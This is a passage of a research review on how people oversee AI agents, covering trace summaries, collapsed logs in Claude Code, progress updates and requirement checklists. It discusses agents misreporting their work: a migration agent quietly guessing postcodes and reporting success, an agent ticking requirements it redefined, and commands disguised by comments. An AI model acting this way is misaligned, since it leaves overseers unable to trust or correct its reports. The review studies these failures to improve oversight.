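The full-trace result fits this account fairly well. An LSAT-style problem is short, and reading a long trace could easily take as much effort as solving the problem. A summary is quick to read, but if it leaves out the step where the reasoning goes wrong, the reader still has to solve the problem to find the error. So the account would predict little benefit from either the trace or the summary, though it doesn't explain why people did worse with the full trace than with no reasoning.

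Fernandes and colleagues see their result as evidence against the account, which they say predicts that effortful explanations reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted the opposite, and in their maze tasks people relied on wrong answers more when the explanation was harder to follow. A better objection to the account is that all three of Fernandes's groups reported about the same workload, between 44 and 46 out of 100. But if the full trace was harder to check, most people may have avoided the effort by not checking it.

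The advantage of medium-length outputs provides weaker support. Short outputs might have left out a step that readers needed, and long ones might have taken too much effort to check, but similar reasoning could have explained almost any pattern after the fact. Friedman and colleagues didn't measure reading time or effort, and the longest output would have taken less than half a minute longer to read than the shortest.

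The results of Palod and colleagues fit the account only in part. As the account predicts, the trace helped only where people couldn't easily check the answer themselves. On problems they said they knew, they judged more answers correctly with the bare answer (80.0%) than with the full trace (63.6%). But the account also predicts the largest gain on the hardest problems, and the gain there was slightly smaller. The trace raised accuracy from 46.7% to 58.9% on problems that people said they couldn't solve, and from 47.4% to 61.7% on those they thought they might solve with more time. These subgroups are small, and the participants sorted the problems themselves.

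A text can also be quick to read without making the answer any easier to check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Participants had either the whole article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI's explanation of the answer. They worked faster with the paragraphs or the explanation than with the whole article. They were about as accurate with the paragraphs as with the whole article, but they missed more errors with the explanation.

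The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, even the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might have done less harm. They thought the whole article might still be the safest choice for complicated answers. The paragraphs let readers compare the AI's claim with something the AI hadn't written. In the migration case, the old database would serve the same purpose.

### Format, unfamiliar terms and density

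Two texts of similar length can differ greatly in how easy they are to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning traces in six formats, with an error planted in some steps. The traces averaged about four steps. With a plain step-by-step trace, people picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of sound traces. When the trace set out a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Even so, slightly more people chose the plan-first format as their favourite.

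Each format received at most 50 of these judgments, split between faulty and sound traces, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Lim and colleagues also didn't hold length constant. But the result suggests that report formats shouldn't be judged by asking people which one they like.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) varied the length of explanations directly, by adding lines and terms. People checked whether a system's output was consistent with its explanation. Longer explanations added around 10 seconds to their response time, and new concepts added around 20. The effect of extra lines was statistically significant in only one of the two subject areas, while the effect of new concepts was significant in both. This suggests that an agent that replaces a line of its report with a new label, such as "pass B", could slow its reader down overall.

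Evidence from real conversations covers longer texts, but nobody controlled their length. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) looked at students who had told an AI tutor that they were confused. For every extra 100 words in the tutor's reply, the odds that the student then showed understanding were about 20% lower. Harder problems may have needed longer replies, so this doesn't show that shorter replies would have helped.

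*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) reports that, in conversations about finance, people were less likely to ask for clarification after a longer reply when replies had little information for their length, but more likely to ask when replies were dense. The two trends crossed at roughly 150 to 200 words, just above the longest output that Friedman's participants read. But a request for clarification shows only that a reader noticed they were confused, so these figures don't count anyone who misread a reply without realising it.

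## Collapsed detail and progress updates during long tasks

An interface can use a layered display, which shows a short overview first and keeps the detail a click or a keypress away. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who designed tools for exploring data, put the principle in 1996 as "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Interface designers call a related practice progressive disclosure, in which a program shows what most people need and keeps everything else behind a button or menu. In a coding agent's log, the overview might be one line for each group of actions, which the user can expand to see the commands and their results. People who tried Magentic-UI, a research interface for supervising agents, wanted this kind of arrangement.

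### Twelve closed rows

Suppose the interface divides the 6,000-word migration account into twelve closed rows of 500 words, with labels such as "Batch 12: 100 records loaded". One row contains the sentence about the guessed postcodes. Reading a row takes about two minutes, so an overseer with ten minutes can read almost five. If they recognise the problem 70% of the time, as before, they have a 28% chance of catching it, the same as if they had spent ten minutes reading the undivided account. If the tidy list reassures them and they open only two rows, the chance drops to about 12%.

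If the label were "100 records loaded, 14 postcodes guessed", the overseer would know which row to open, and might not need to open it at all. With the plain labels, the full account is still available, but nothing in the overview gives the reader a reason to look for it. In practice, the guesses are then nearly as hard to notice as ones that a summary leaves out.

Software can easily write a label that counts records or failed commands, but to write the better label, it would have to detect that those 14 values were guesses.

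### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

In early 2026 users of Claude Code argued with Anthropic about what such an overview should contain. The program, which runs in a terminal, used to name each file the agent read and each pattern it searched for. Version 2.1.20, released on 27 January, replaced the names with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) has only one entry about these lines for that version, and it concerns their tense, with "Reading" used while the agent works and "Read" afterwards.

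Users complained on Hacker News. One had often seen from the file names that Claude needed more context and interrupted to supply it. Another, a chief technology officer, explained that in a large company's code, files with "payment" in their names can belong to different parts of the business. At least once a day the agent started in the wrong part, which this user blamed on hurried prompts. The file names made the mistake obvious within about three seconds, and the user could then turn to another task. Several people asked what they were supposed to do with only a count of files. The line "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the files are right or wrong, so it can't help users decide whether to step in.

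Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the agent's output had become overwhelming. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. A year later it often ran for minutes, hours or days. Terminals have little space and a single font size, and some draw text slowly. Cherny wrote that Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before release and that most users preferred it, but that the company had "missed the mark for a subset of our users". Some programmers disputed the point about slow terminals, because terminals have handled large amounts of text for decades.

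People who wanted the file names back could turn on verbose mode, but that also showed the model's reasoning and the full transcripts of subagents, the helper agents started by the main one. Anthropic then reduced verbose mode to the file names and left most of the rest behind a keyboard shortcut. The mode kept its old name, and some users continued to reject it because of how it used to work. Cherny conceded that the team probably should have renamed it.

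A blind programmer who leads technology at an accessibility company raised a different objection in the same discussion. Sighted users can skim past lines they don't want, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. For this user, the short display gave "no information" and the verbose one gave "all information", while the old list of names had been a usable middle ground. Layered displays don't work well for readers who can't glance at the overview and skip around in the detail.

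All of this is testimony, and nobody counted how often a file name led someone to stop the agent, or whether more mistakes got through after the names disappeared. People who liked the shorter display had little reason to join the thread, and Cherny gave no figures for the majority who preferred it. The users' account is at least plausible, because Anthropic's usage data had shown that experienced users interrupted more often when something looked unusual, and they would rarely notice anything unusual in a count of files.

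### Later changes to the display

On 17 February, in version 2.1.45, Anthropic began showing the name of the current file or search pattern beneath the collapsed line while the agent is working on it. The names vanish when the row collapses, according to the description of *Show File in Collapsed Read*, an outside developer's patch that keeps them visible. Without the patch, someone who is watching can catch a mistake as it happens, but someone who checks ten minutes later sees only "Read 3 files" unless they use verbose mode. That description was online in June 2026, and the default may have changed since, because Anthropic updates the program several times a week. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) reported that another user built a separate log viewer as a "middle ground".

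Anthropic also stopped showing the model's reasoning by default. In April, Cherny explained that most people don't look at it and that leaving it out makes the program respond faster. Users can turn summaries of it back on. But the number of people who read the reasoning is a poor measure of its value. One user in the February thread had often seen the model write that it needed to look into several things and then not do so, and had caught this by reading the reasoning. If one user in twenty reads the reasoning and catches serious mistakes that way, someone looking only at usage figures could still conclude that hardly anyone needs it.

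A short row can also misrepresent the action it stands for. Programmers can start a command with a comment, a line that the computer ignores. Until a security fix on 17 April, Claude Code didn't always show the rest of a command that began this way, so one that deleted files could have appeared in the record as "# list the files". The fix shows such commands in full. In a change dated 30 October, Anthropic (2026) applied similar reasoning to approvals. Claude Code lists actions it has recently blocked, and users can no longer approve one that they can't read in full, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal window. This ensures that the text is on the screen but not that anyone reads it. In Anthropic's own test of permission prompts, most people approved a plainly dangerous command.

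Sometimes the main view omits an event. It used to show nothing when the software that checks risky actions returned no answer about a subagent's proposed action. Anthropic added a notice for this on 3 November.

### When the agent goes quiet

Overseers who don't watch the log depend on the agent's updates. Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates than Fable 5, and Anthropic reports that the difference grows at higher effort settings and over longer chains of tool calls. Users may see nothing for minutes at a time.

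When an overseer sees no progress updates during a long task, they can't tell whether the model wrote none or the software discarded them. Between tool calls, the model may write short notes about what it has just found and what it will do next. The developer's software receives these notes in a separate field, which is empty under the default display setting, "omitted". The setting "updates" fills the field with the notes, and "summarized" adds a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check the setting first, then look for old instructions that discourage updates, and only then ask the model for more.

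If the developer does want more updates, Anthropic suggests asking for one line before the work starts, brief notes along the way and a recap at the end. The first line can be particularly useful. If the agent wrote "I'm going to copy the customer records and fill in any missing postcodes", the person overseeing the migration could object before it guessed any postcodes.

Each update takes the overseer away from something else, so more updates aren't always better. Anthropic recommends that Fable 5 stop and wait for the user only before a destructive or irreversible action, when the scope of the task really changes, or when it needs something only the user can provide. Filling in 14 postcodes might not meet any of these conditions. It would be easy to reverse if the agent kept a list, and the agent may not treat it as a change of scope. An update that doesn't pause the work suits this case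 better. Since April, Claude Code has also been able to send notifications to a user's phone, and one setting lets Claude decide when to send them. The model then has to judge what is worth an interruption, much as it does what to put in a report.

### Coming back after an hour or a day

People often leave agents running and return much later. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) described leaving sessions for an hour, and often for a day or longer. He had 11 open at the time.

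Psychologists who study interruptions measure the resumption lag, the time between returning to a task and taking the first step in it. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published a theory in 2002 that memory of an unfinished goal fades while a person attends to something else, and that a cue connected with the goal helps to bring it back. A programmer might leave the cursor on the line they were about to change, which works because the task doesn't change while they are away. An agent keeps working while its overseer is away, so a reminder of the original request would help the overseer recall what they asked for, but they would still have to learn what has happened since.

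Anthropic has built several aids for this. A feature from 14 April gives users a recap when they return to a session or type a command. By July, according to Anthropic (2026), the screen that lists several agents showed a coloured word for each agent's state and a headline written by a classifier. These are also overviews, so they have the same weakness as the twelve closed rows. A headline such as "Migration finished" gives a person with 11 sessions no reason to open that one first.

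Users rely more on the final message when the interface hides everything else. Claude Code's focus view, which Anthropic added on 8 April, shows only the user's request, a one-line summary of the agent's tool use and the size of its edits, and the final response. Two days later, Anthropic changed it so that Claude writes a more self-contained summary, to account for the user seeing only its last message.

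Anthropic similarly instructs Fable 5 to write its final message as "a re-grounding, not a continuation of your working thread" when the user has been away for a long time. The message should state the outcome, then the one or two things the model needs from the user, explaining each as if it were new. In the migration case, "the 14 from earlier still need checking" would not follow this instruction even if the agent had sent an update about them at noon, because the overseer may have missed or forgotten that update.

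The agent can also lose its earlier reasoning. On 26 March Anthropic began deleting the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster. According to the company's account, relayed by Willison, a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn of those sessions, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. An overseer who returned to such a session and asked why the agent had chosen a method might have been asking a model that no longer had access to the reasoning behind that choice.

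### Output that only the model sees

An agent may write as if it has told the user something when it hasn't. Many interfaces collapse command output, but the model still receives all of it. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1 may run a command to "show" the user a result that the interface never displays. The migration agent might print the names of the 14 customers this way and then write "please check the customers listed above", even though no list appears on the overseer's screen.

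Anthropic addresses this by telling the model what the user can see. Each time the developer's software returns output that the interface hides, it adds a note saying that only the model sees that output and that the reply must include anything the user needs. The software can mark the note as temporary, so it drops out of the model's context after the user's next message.

Conversely, software may shorten or rephrase the model's words before the user reads them. That does little harm to "still loading batch 7", but it could easily turn "14 postcodes are guesses" into "postcodes complete". For text that must arrive word for word, Anthropic suggests giving the agent a "send_to_user" tool. The agent passes a message to the tool, the interface displays it unchanged, and the tool returns an acknowledgement so that the agent can continue. This works because the system never summarises what a model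 passes to a tool. Anthropic recommends the tool for finished work such as a drafted email, for updates with specific numbers, and for direct answers to questions the user asks partway through.

Fable 5 rarely uses the tool unless the developer also tells it when to. The developer should also tell it not to use the tool for routine narration, because important messages would get lost among the routine ones. The tool guarantees only that the overseer receives the agent's message word for word, so if the agent doesn't think the postcodes are worth mentioning, or reports the wrong number of them, the mistake will reach the overseer unchanged.

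### Fading words instead of removing them

The display that Glassman and her co-authors prefer to summaries shortens what people read by greying the less important words instead of writing a new text. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024), by Gu and colleagues, describes how it works. The software repeatedly deletes words from each sentence, keeping every version grammatical. The words that remain in the last version appear darkest and those deleted first appear palest, so a reader can read just the dark words as complete sentences.

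Participants liked the grey text, especially how it revealed layers of detail around the core of each sentence. They generally agreed that it made better choices about what to fade than the closest earlier method. They tended to read the darker words first to get the main idea, which gave them a framework for the rest. But an overseer, unlike the participants, has no list of comprehension questions to answer and may not know that anything is wrong.

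Consider this sentence from the migration account: "The NOT NULL constraint on postal_code failed for 14 rows, so I filled them with the most common value for the matching town and re-applied the constraint successfully." Software could shorten it in at least two grammatical ways:

> The constraint failed for 14 rows, so I filled them with the most common value.

> The constraint failed, so I re-applied the constraint successfully.

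The first puts the guess in dark type, while the second leaves it in pale grey, so a hurried reader would see a problem followed by a success. The reader can still read the grey words without opening anything, which makes grey text safer than a collapsed row. But grey text doesn't make the account shorter on the page, and it can't restore a fact the agent never wrote down.

### What legal professionals thought of it

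Lawyers are a demanding audience for this technique because a single word can change an obligation. For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals from several countries, averaging 16.5 years in the profession. In video calls of 60 to 75 minutes, the researchers demonstrated the faded text and two other prototypes and asked where each might fit into the participants' work.

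Of the participants who compared the faded text with AI-generated summaries, ten preferred the faded text and four preferred the summaries. Those who favoured the faded text liked having the context in view, so that they could check a point without searching another document. One said of AI summaries, "I don't know what got left out." Of the four who preferred summaries, one could not ignore the grey words and kept trying to read everything. Another wanted an interpretation of the text rather than the same text in different shades.

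Nine participants worried about missing something important in the faded words, such as modifiers like "at least", cross-references, or the difference between "must" and "may". One called the display "totally useless" to a lawyer, who has to read every word, although the same person preferred AI summaries, which leave out far more. One participant thought the display would spare them the first reading, while another would use it only to refresh their memory after reading the whole document.

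The interviews show what experienced readers expect from the display, but not how well they would read with it. The sample text came from research papers on human–computer interaction. The first participant tried the prototypes directly but got results that made no legal sense, so the others only watched a demonstration. Gu had also led the work on the faded text, so participants may have been polite about it. The researchers tried to limit this by asking participants what kinds of tools would be useful in their own work.

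Another prototype, AbstractExplorer, lines up similar sentences from many documents so that readers can compare them. Swoopes and colleagues report that participants thought it could help them find unusual clauses in contracts. For the faded text, one participant suggested showing only what had changed between versions of a contract, or between contracts based on the same template. Either idea could help an overseer who gets a similar report from an agent every morning. If the agent reports on 29 mornings that it rejected no records, and on the thirtieth that it filled in 14 postcodes, lining up those sentences would make the last one stand out, even if the agent didn't recognise that it mattered.

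Several participants also asked for a switch that would hide the grey words completely or collapse the less important passages until they wanted to read them. Glassman and her co-authors consider the option to hide the words a flaw. Either change would turn the faded text back into a layered display.

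## Reports organised by requirements and assumptions

An agent's report usually follows the order in which the agent worked. It could instead follow the user's request, listing each requirement, whether the agent met it, and what the agent had to assume. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies that led to this design, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the last study, participants who used the design found errors faster, but they missed just as many as before and were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

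All three studies used Magentic-UI, the open-source prototype that Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues introduced in *Magentic-UI* (2025). Its agent uses a web browser. The person overseeing the agent can edit its plan before it starts, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions the agent can't undo. The trace shows the plan, a description of every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots.

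### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

The first study looked at how people check this trace. Participants ran three tasks at once, as a busy user might, and could change the plan or try again. The table leaves out attempts that timed out or had technical problems.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to an alphabetical file | 10 | 5 |
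| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section.

The aquarium task involved a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, planning four visits in a year. The saving is the cost of day tickets for four visits minus the cost of the passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants in those runs noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the correct answer.

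If the estimate were $5 too low, the total for the five-year-old's tickets over four visits would be $20 too low, and the agent might report a saving of $40 when the real figure was $60. The $40 figure would not look odd, so to find the error the participant would have to come across the estimate in the trace and recognise it as one.

The task involved other assumptions too. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different rule: the average price, the highest price, or the weekend price. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In scoring the results, the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so stricter scoring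 could have produced worse results.

The agent's assumption about residency depended on the website. The agent consistently assumed that the family was local when it used the Seattle Children's Museum site, which shows all its prices on one page. On the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box, the agent assumed that the family was not local. A user who asked about both attractions could have got answers based on incompatible assumptions about where they lived.

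Participants found the trace verbose and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to if they didn't check it immediately. But everyone used the same display, so the study can't show that verbosity caused the missed errors. Some failures were also the agent's alone, since it failed to get the resident prices even for the two participants who asked for them.

### A flowchart, cited text or a checklist

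For the second study, the researchers made three shorter versions of the trace. One was a flowchart that showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Another, the cited text, explained the answer in a few sentences, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third, called a specification, had a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains. For a museum membership, an assumption might be that the family won't bring guests.

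Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged answers from tasks the agent had already finished. They could call an answer right, wrong or impossible to confirm, and could always open the full trace. With each version, they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
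| Right answers judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
| Times people referred to the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Average preference (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The full Magentic-UI trace was the least preferred display, with an average rank of 3.00. But when the researchers asked eight of the participants which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first because of its detail. Opinions varied widely, and each of the four displays was at least one participant's favourite and another's least favourite.

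Participants judged wrong answers most accurately with the checklist, but the researchers used different tasks for each version. Each version had only two wrong answers, so one easy task could account for much of the lead. After the study had begun, the researchers also decided to accept "impossible to confirm" as a verdict on some tasks. These included both wrong answers shown with cited text but only one of the two shown with each other version, so an undecided participant had a better chance of being marked correct with cited text.

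People spent over two minutes longer per answer with the checklist than with either alternative, and they went back to the full trace more often. This also complicates the findings, because the checklist may have pointed them to the errors, or it may have confused them enough to make them look at everything again.

### Why a sensible process hid wrong answers

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another thought it was logical for the agent to go to the organisation's website and open its staff directory. The flowchart, which put the process first, had the lowest score on wrong answers.

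An agent can carry out a good plan badly, though a bad plan will usually lead to a bad result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent had a top-quality plan in 717 cases but still got the wrong result in 235 (33%) of them. Letting people edit the plan or supervise its execution did not make their trust match the agent's performance any better. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people, though they didn't test this by comparing plausible plans with implausible ones.

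Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to judge whether agents had completed tasks on the web. One evaluator described a task in which an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted the cars by price, and the evaluator was inclined to trust the result. But a cheaper car was still visible in the list, which the evaluator realised only after reading an AI checker's verdict.

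A flowchart of that search would show the filters, the sorting and the selection, and every box would look right. To find the error, the overseer has to compare the chosen car with the others on the screen. If the report lists a requirement such as "no cheaper car meets the conditions", the overseer knows to make that comparison.

Supporting evidence could reassure people in the same way. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study accepted wrong answers because they could see a screenshot for each point, though several hadn't looked at every screenshot when a point had more than one.

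### Lost without the process

Removing the process caused a different problem. One participant said the checklist left the context "very torn apart", and another didn't know how to use its separate points to reach a decision.

The order of events helps people judge how far an error spreads. If the agent opened last year's price list at the start, every later sum is wrong, even if it did the arithmetic carefully. A checklist might mark the price list requirement as unmet but still tick the arithmetic. A participant similarly complained that the cited text sometimes reversed the order of the steps. They said that if the steps were in order, they could see an early error and know at once that nothing after it was reliable.

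Participants still praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, and said the other two versions gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any".

### The checklist joined to the trace

The researchers then built an interface that kept the full trace and placed the requirements and assumptions below it. A green tick marked a completed requirement, a yellow question mark meant the agent had not found enough information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Selecting an item scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both. The interface also linked to the websites the agent had used and included a short cited summary, which most people ignored.

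Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Two answers in each set of four were wrong. The researchers varied which tasks they paired with each interface, and this removed the main weakness of the second study. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely. After each verdict, they rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

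| | Ordinary trace | Combined interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 | |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
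| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The new interface didn't help people catch more errors than the ordinary trace did. The small difference in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary trace.

### What Hedges' g measures

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread around them, so that researchers can compare effects on seconds with effects on a seven-point scale. For two separate groups of results, the formula is:

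g = (difference between the averages ÷ pooled standard deviation) × (1 − 3 / (4 × (n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1))

The last factor is a correction, because small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. People caught 13 errors with each interface, and were 41 seconds faster on average with the new one. Dividing −41 by the pooled standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives about −0.67, and the correction factor of 0.97 brings this to −0.65. If the times are normally distributed, a typical catch with the new interface was faster than about 74% of those with the old one.

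By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels describe the effect's size relative to the spread, not its reliability. The interval for the time saved includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The average saving across all answers, including those with mistakes, was only 12 seconds.

The time comparison also covers only the errors that people caught, and those caught with one interface could have been easier than those caught with the other. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero. It also treats judgments as independent although each person made several, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

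### Confidence without better detection

People using the ordinary trace were less confident on average when they wrongly accepted an answer (3.64) than when they rightly accepted one (5.05). With the combined interface, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71 respectively, so low confidence no longer indicated a mistake. However, each average for wrongly accepted answers is based on only 11 judgments.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the prominent green ticks may have helped raise confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own trace, so the interface would show one if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. One participant accepted an answer because the planning steps, the requirements and the assumptions all "make sense". A plausible process had also persuaded people in the second study.

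Participants may also have relied on the interface less than they would in ordinary use. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which could have made their accuracy similar with both displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

All the participants worked at the same firm and had used agents before, so people with less experience might do worse with either display. More importantly, the researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, and software that had to produce them could leave out the one that mattered.

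A later system, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), automates part of this work. It uses an AI model to pick out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. It found 86% of the pages that people had marked as evidence. In a study with 14 participants, those who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds with an ordinary chat display. Participants got 46 of 56 answers right with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, so here too the gain was clearer in speed than in accuracy. HANSEL shows what the agent looked at but doesn't list the agent's assumptions.

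### The customer records as a checklist

Suppose the user had asked the migration agent to move every customer's details unchanged, in a form that the billing program could read. A report built on requirements and assumptions might say:

> All 1,200 customers are in the new database, but 14 of their postcodes are guesses.
>
> Requirements
>
> - Met: every customer is in the new database. I compared the customer numbers in both.
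> - Not met: every customer's details are unchanged. I filled in 14 missing postcodes and reformatted 1,143 phone numbers.
> - Unknown: the billing program can read the new records. I have no access to it.
>
> Assumptions
>
> - A guessed postcode is better than leaving the customer out, because the new database does not accept a blank. I used the most common postcode in each customer's town. Some are probably wrong, so I suggest checking the list in guessed_postcodes.csv before you post anything.
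> - You want phone numbers in international format.

This version takes about half a minute to read, compared with 17 seconds for the four-sentence version, but the overseer learns about the phone numbers and the untested billing program. The overseer can also reject any of the assumptions. For example, they might prefer to leave out the 14 customers until someone has asked for their postcodes.

The wording of the requirements matters a great deal. If the second requirement were "every customer has a postcode", the agent could truthfully tick it even with guessed postcodes. An overseer who trusted the tick would be worse off than one with no checklist.

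### Who would find the assumptions

The user is the best person to write the requirements, because they know what the records are for. But they can't list an assumption about blank postcodes if they don't know that any are blank. They may also forget to mention things that seem obvious to them. A developer interviewed for *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) said that some constraints on a project existed only "in someone's head".

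The agent could record each choice as it makes it. WAYPOINT, a tool for reviewing a coding agent's plan before work starts, has a similar requirement. The agent must state whether each assumption rests on code it has read, a named outside source, a test it will run later, or only its own assertion. It then rereads the finished plan for assumptions it left unstated. Sixteen developers who tried both WAYPOINT and an ordinary planning mode reported more control with WAYPOINT but spent longer reviewing. Neither result measures how many unstated assumptions the rereading finds. A migration agent would also have to repeat the process after the work, since it might not discover the blank postcodes until the new database rejected them.

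An agent can also consider an option that meets a stated requirement and then commit to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) calls this *specification satisficing*. The migration agent might decide that filling in a blank doesn't count as changing a customer's details. It would then mark the second requirement as met and see no assumption to report.

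A separate AI checker would not have to rely on that reasoning. Rosset and colleagues built one that writes its requirements from the task alone, before it is given a record of what the agent did. When a single prompt covered both writing the requirements and scoring the agent against them, the model tailored the requirements to the agent's behaviour. Human evaluators gave their own verdicts on 106 web tasks and then saw the checker's. They changed 34 verdicts about whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. Some evaluators may have deferred to the checker, but one described going back to the screenshots and finding that the agent had listed services that appeared in none of them.

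Checkers can also invent requirements. When an earlier version of the checker assessed a search for a concert and for songs by its performers, it penalised the agent for omitting ticket information and links that nobody had requested. Invented requirements give the overseer more to read and can raise false alarms about correct work.

Even a list of genuine requirements can be too long. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested AI checkers on investment-banking tasks with requirements written by experts. The median task had 104 requirements. An overseer could not read that many for every job, so a report would have to put the unmet and unknown ones first and collapse the rest.

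Their own checker opens the agent's files and can run its own tests on them. Using Gemini 3 Flash, it achieved an F1 score of 0.864 at identifying unmet requirements. F1 combines the share of unmet requirements that the checker finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1. For the migration, a similar checker could compare the two databases itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

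That works only if the checker can see all the data. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an agent whose search tool returned 20 of 4,772 matching documents with the message "Found 20 document(s)". Neither the agent nor a checker that saw only the tool's output could have learned about the other 4,752. If the company really had 1,900 customers, and the tool that reads the old database stopped at 1,200 without a warning, the agent and the checker would both mark the first requirement as met.

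## Citations, warnings and prompts to check

A passed check can persuade people to stop looking, even when they know the check is weak. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each oversaw a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught on two, and had a defect that the checks missed on two. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

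They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that people who missed a defect would have found it by looking for longer.

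### Checks that could not find the defect

Most participants did more than the required check, but they often tested the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and a test with cancelled charges would not.

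| What happened on the silent-defect tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Participant checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
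| Participant resolved the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, participants never tested anything specific to the task. Skill seems to have helped, though the groups were small. The seven self-rated advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects, and the six beginners resolved 17%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

An agent could help by reporting what the checks leave out. "All 38 validation checks pass" would be much more useful if followed by "None of them tests whether a postcode is correct." The researchers suggest something similar for future systems but did not try it.

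### The effect of a recent failure

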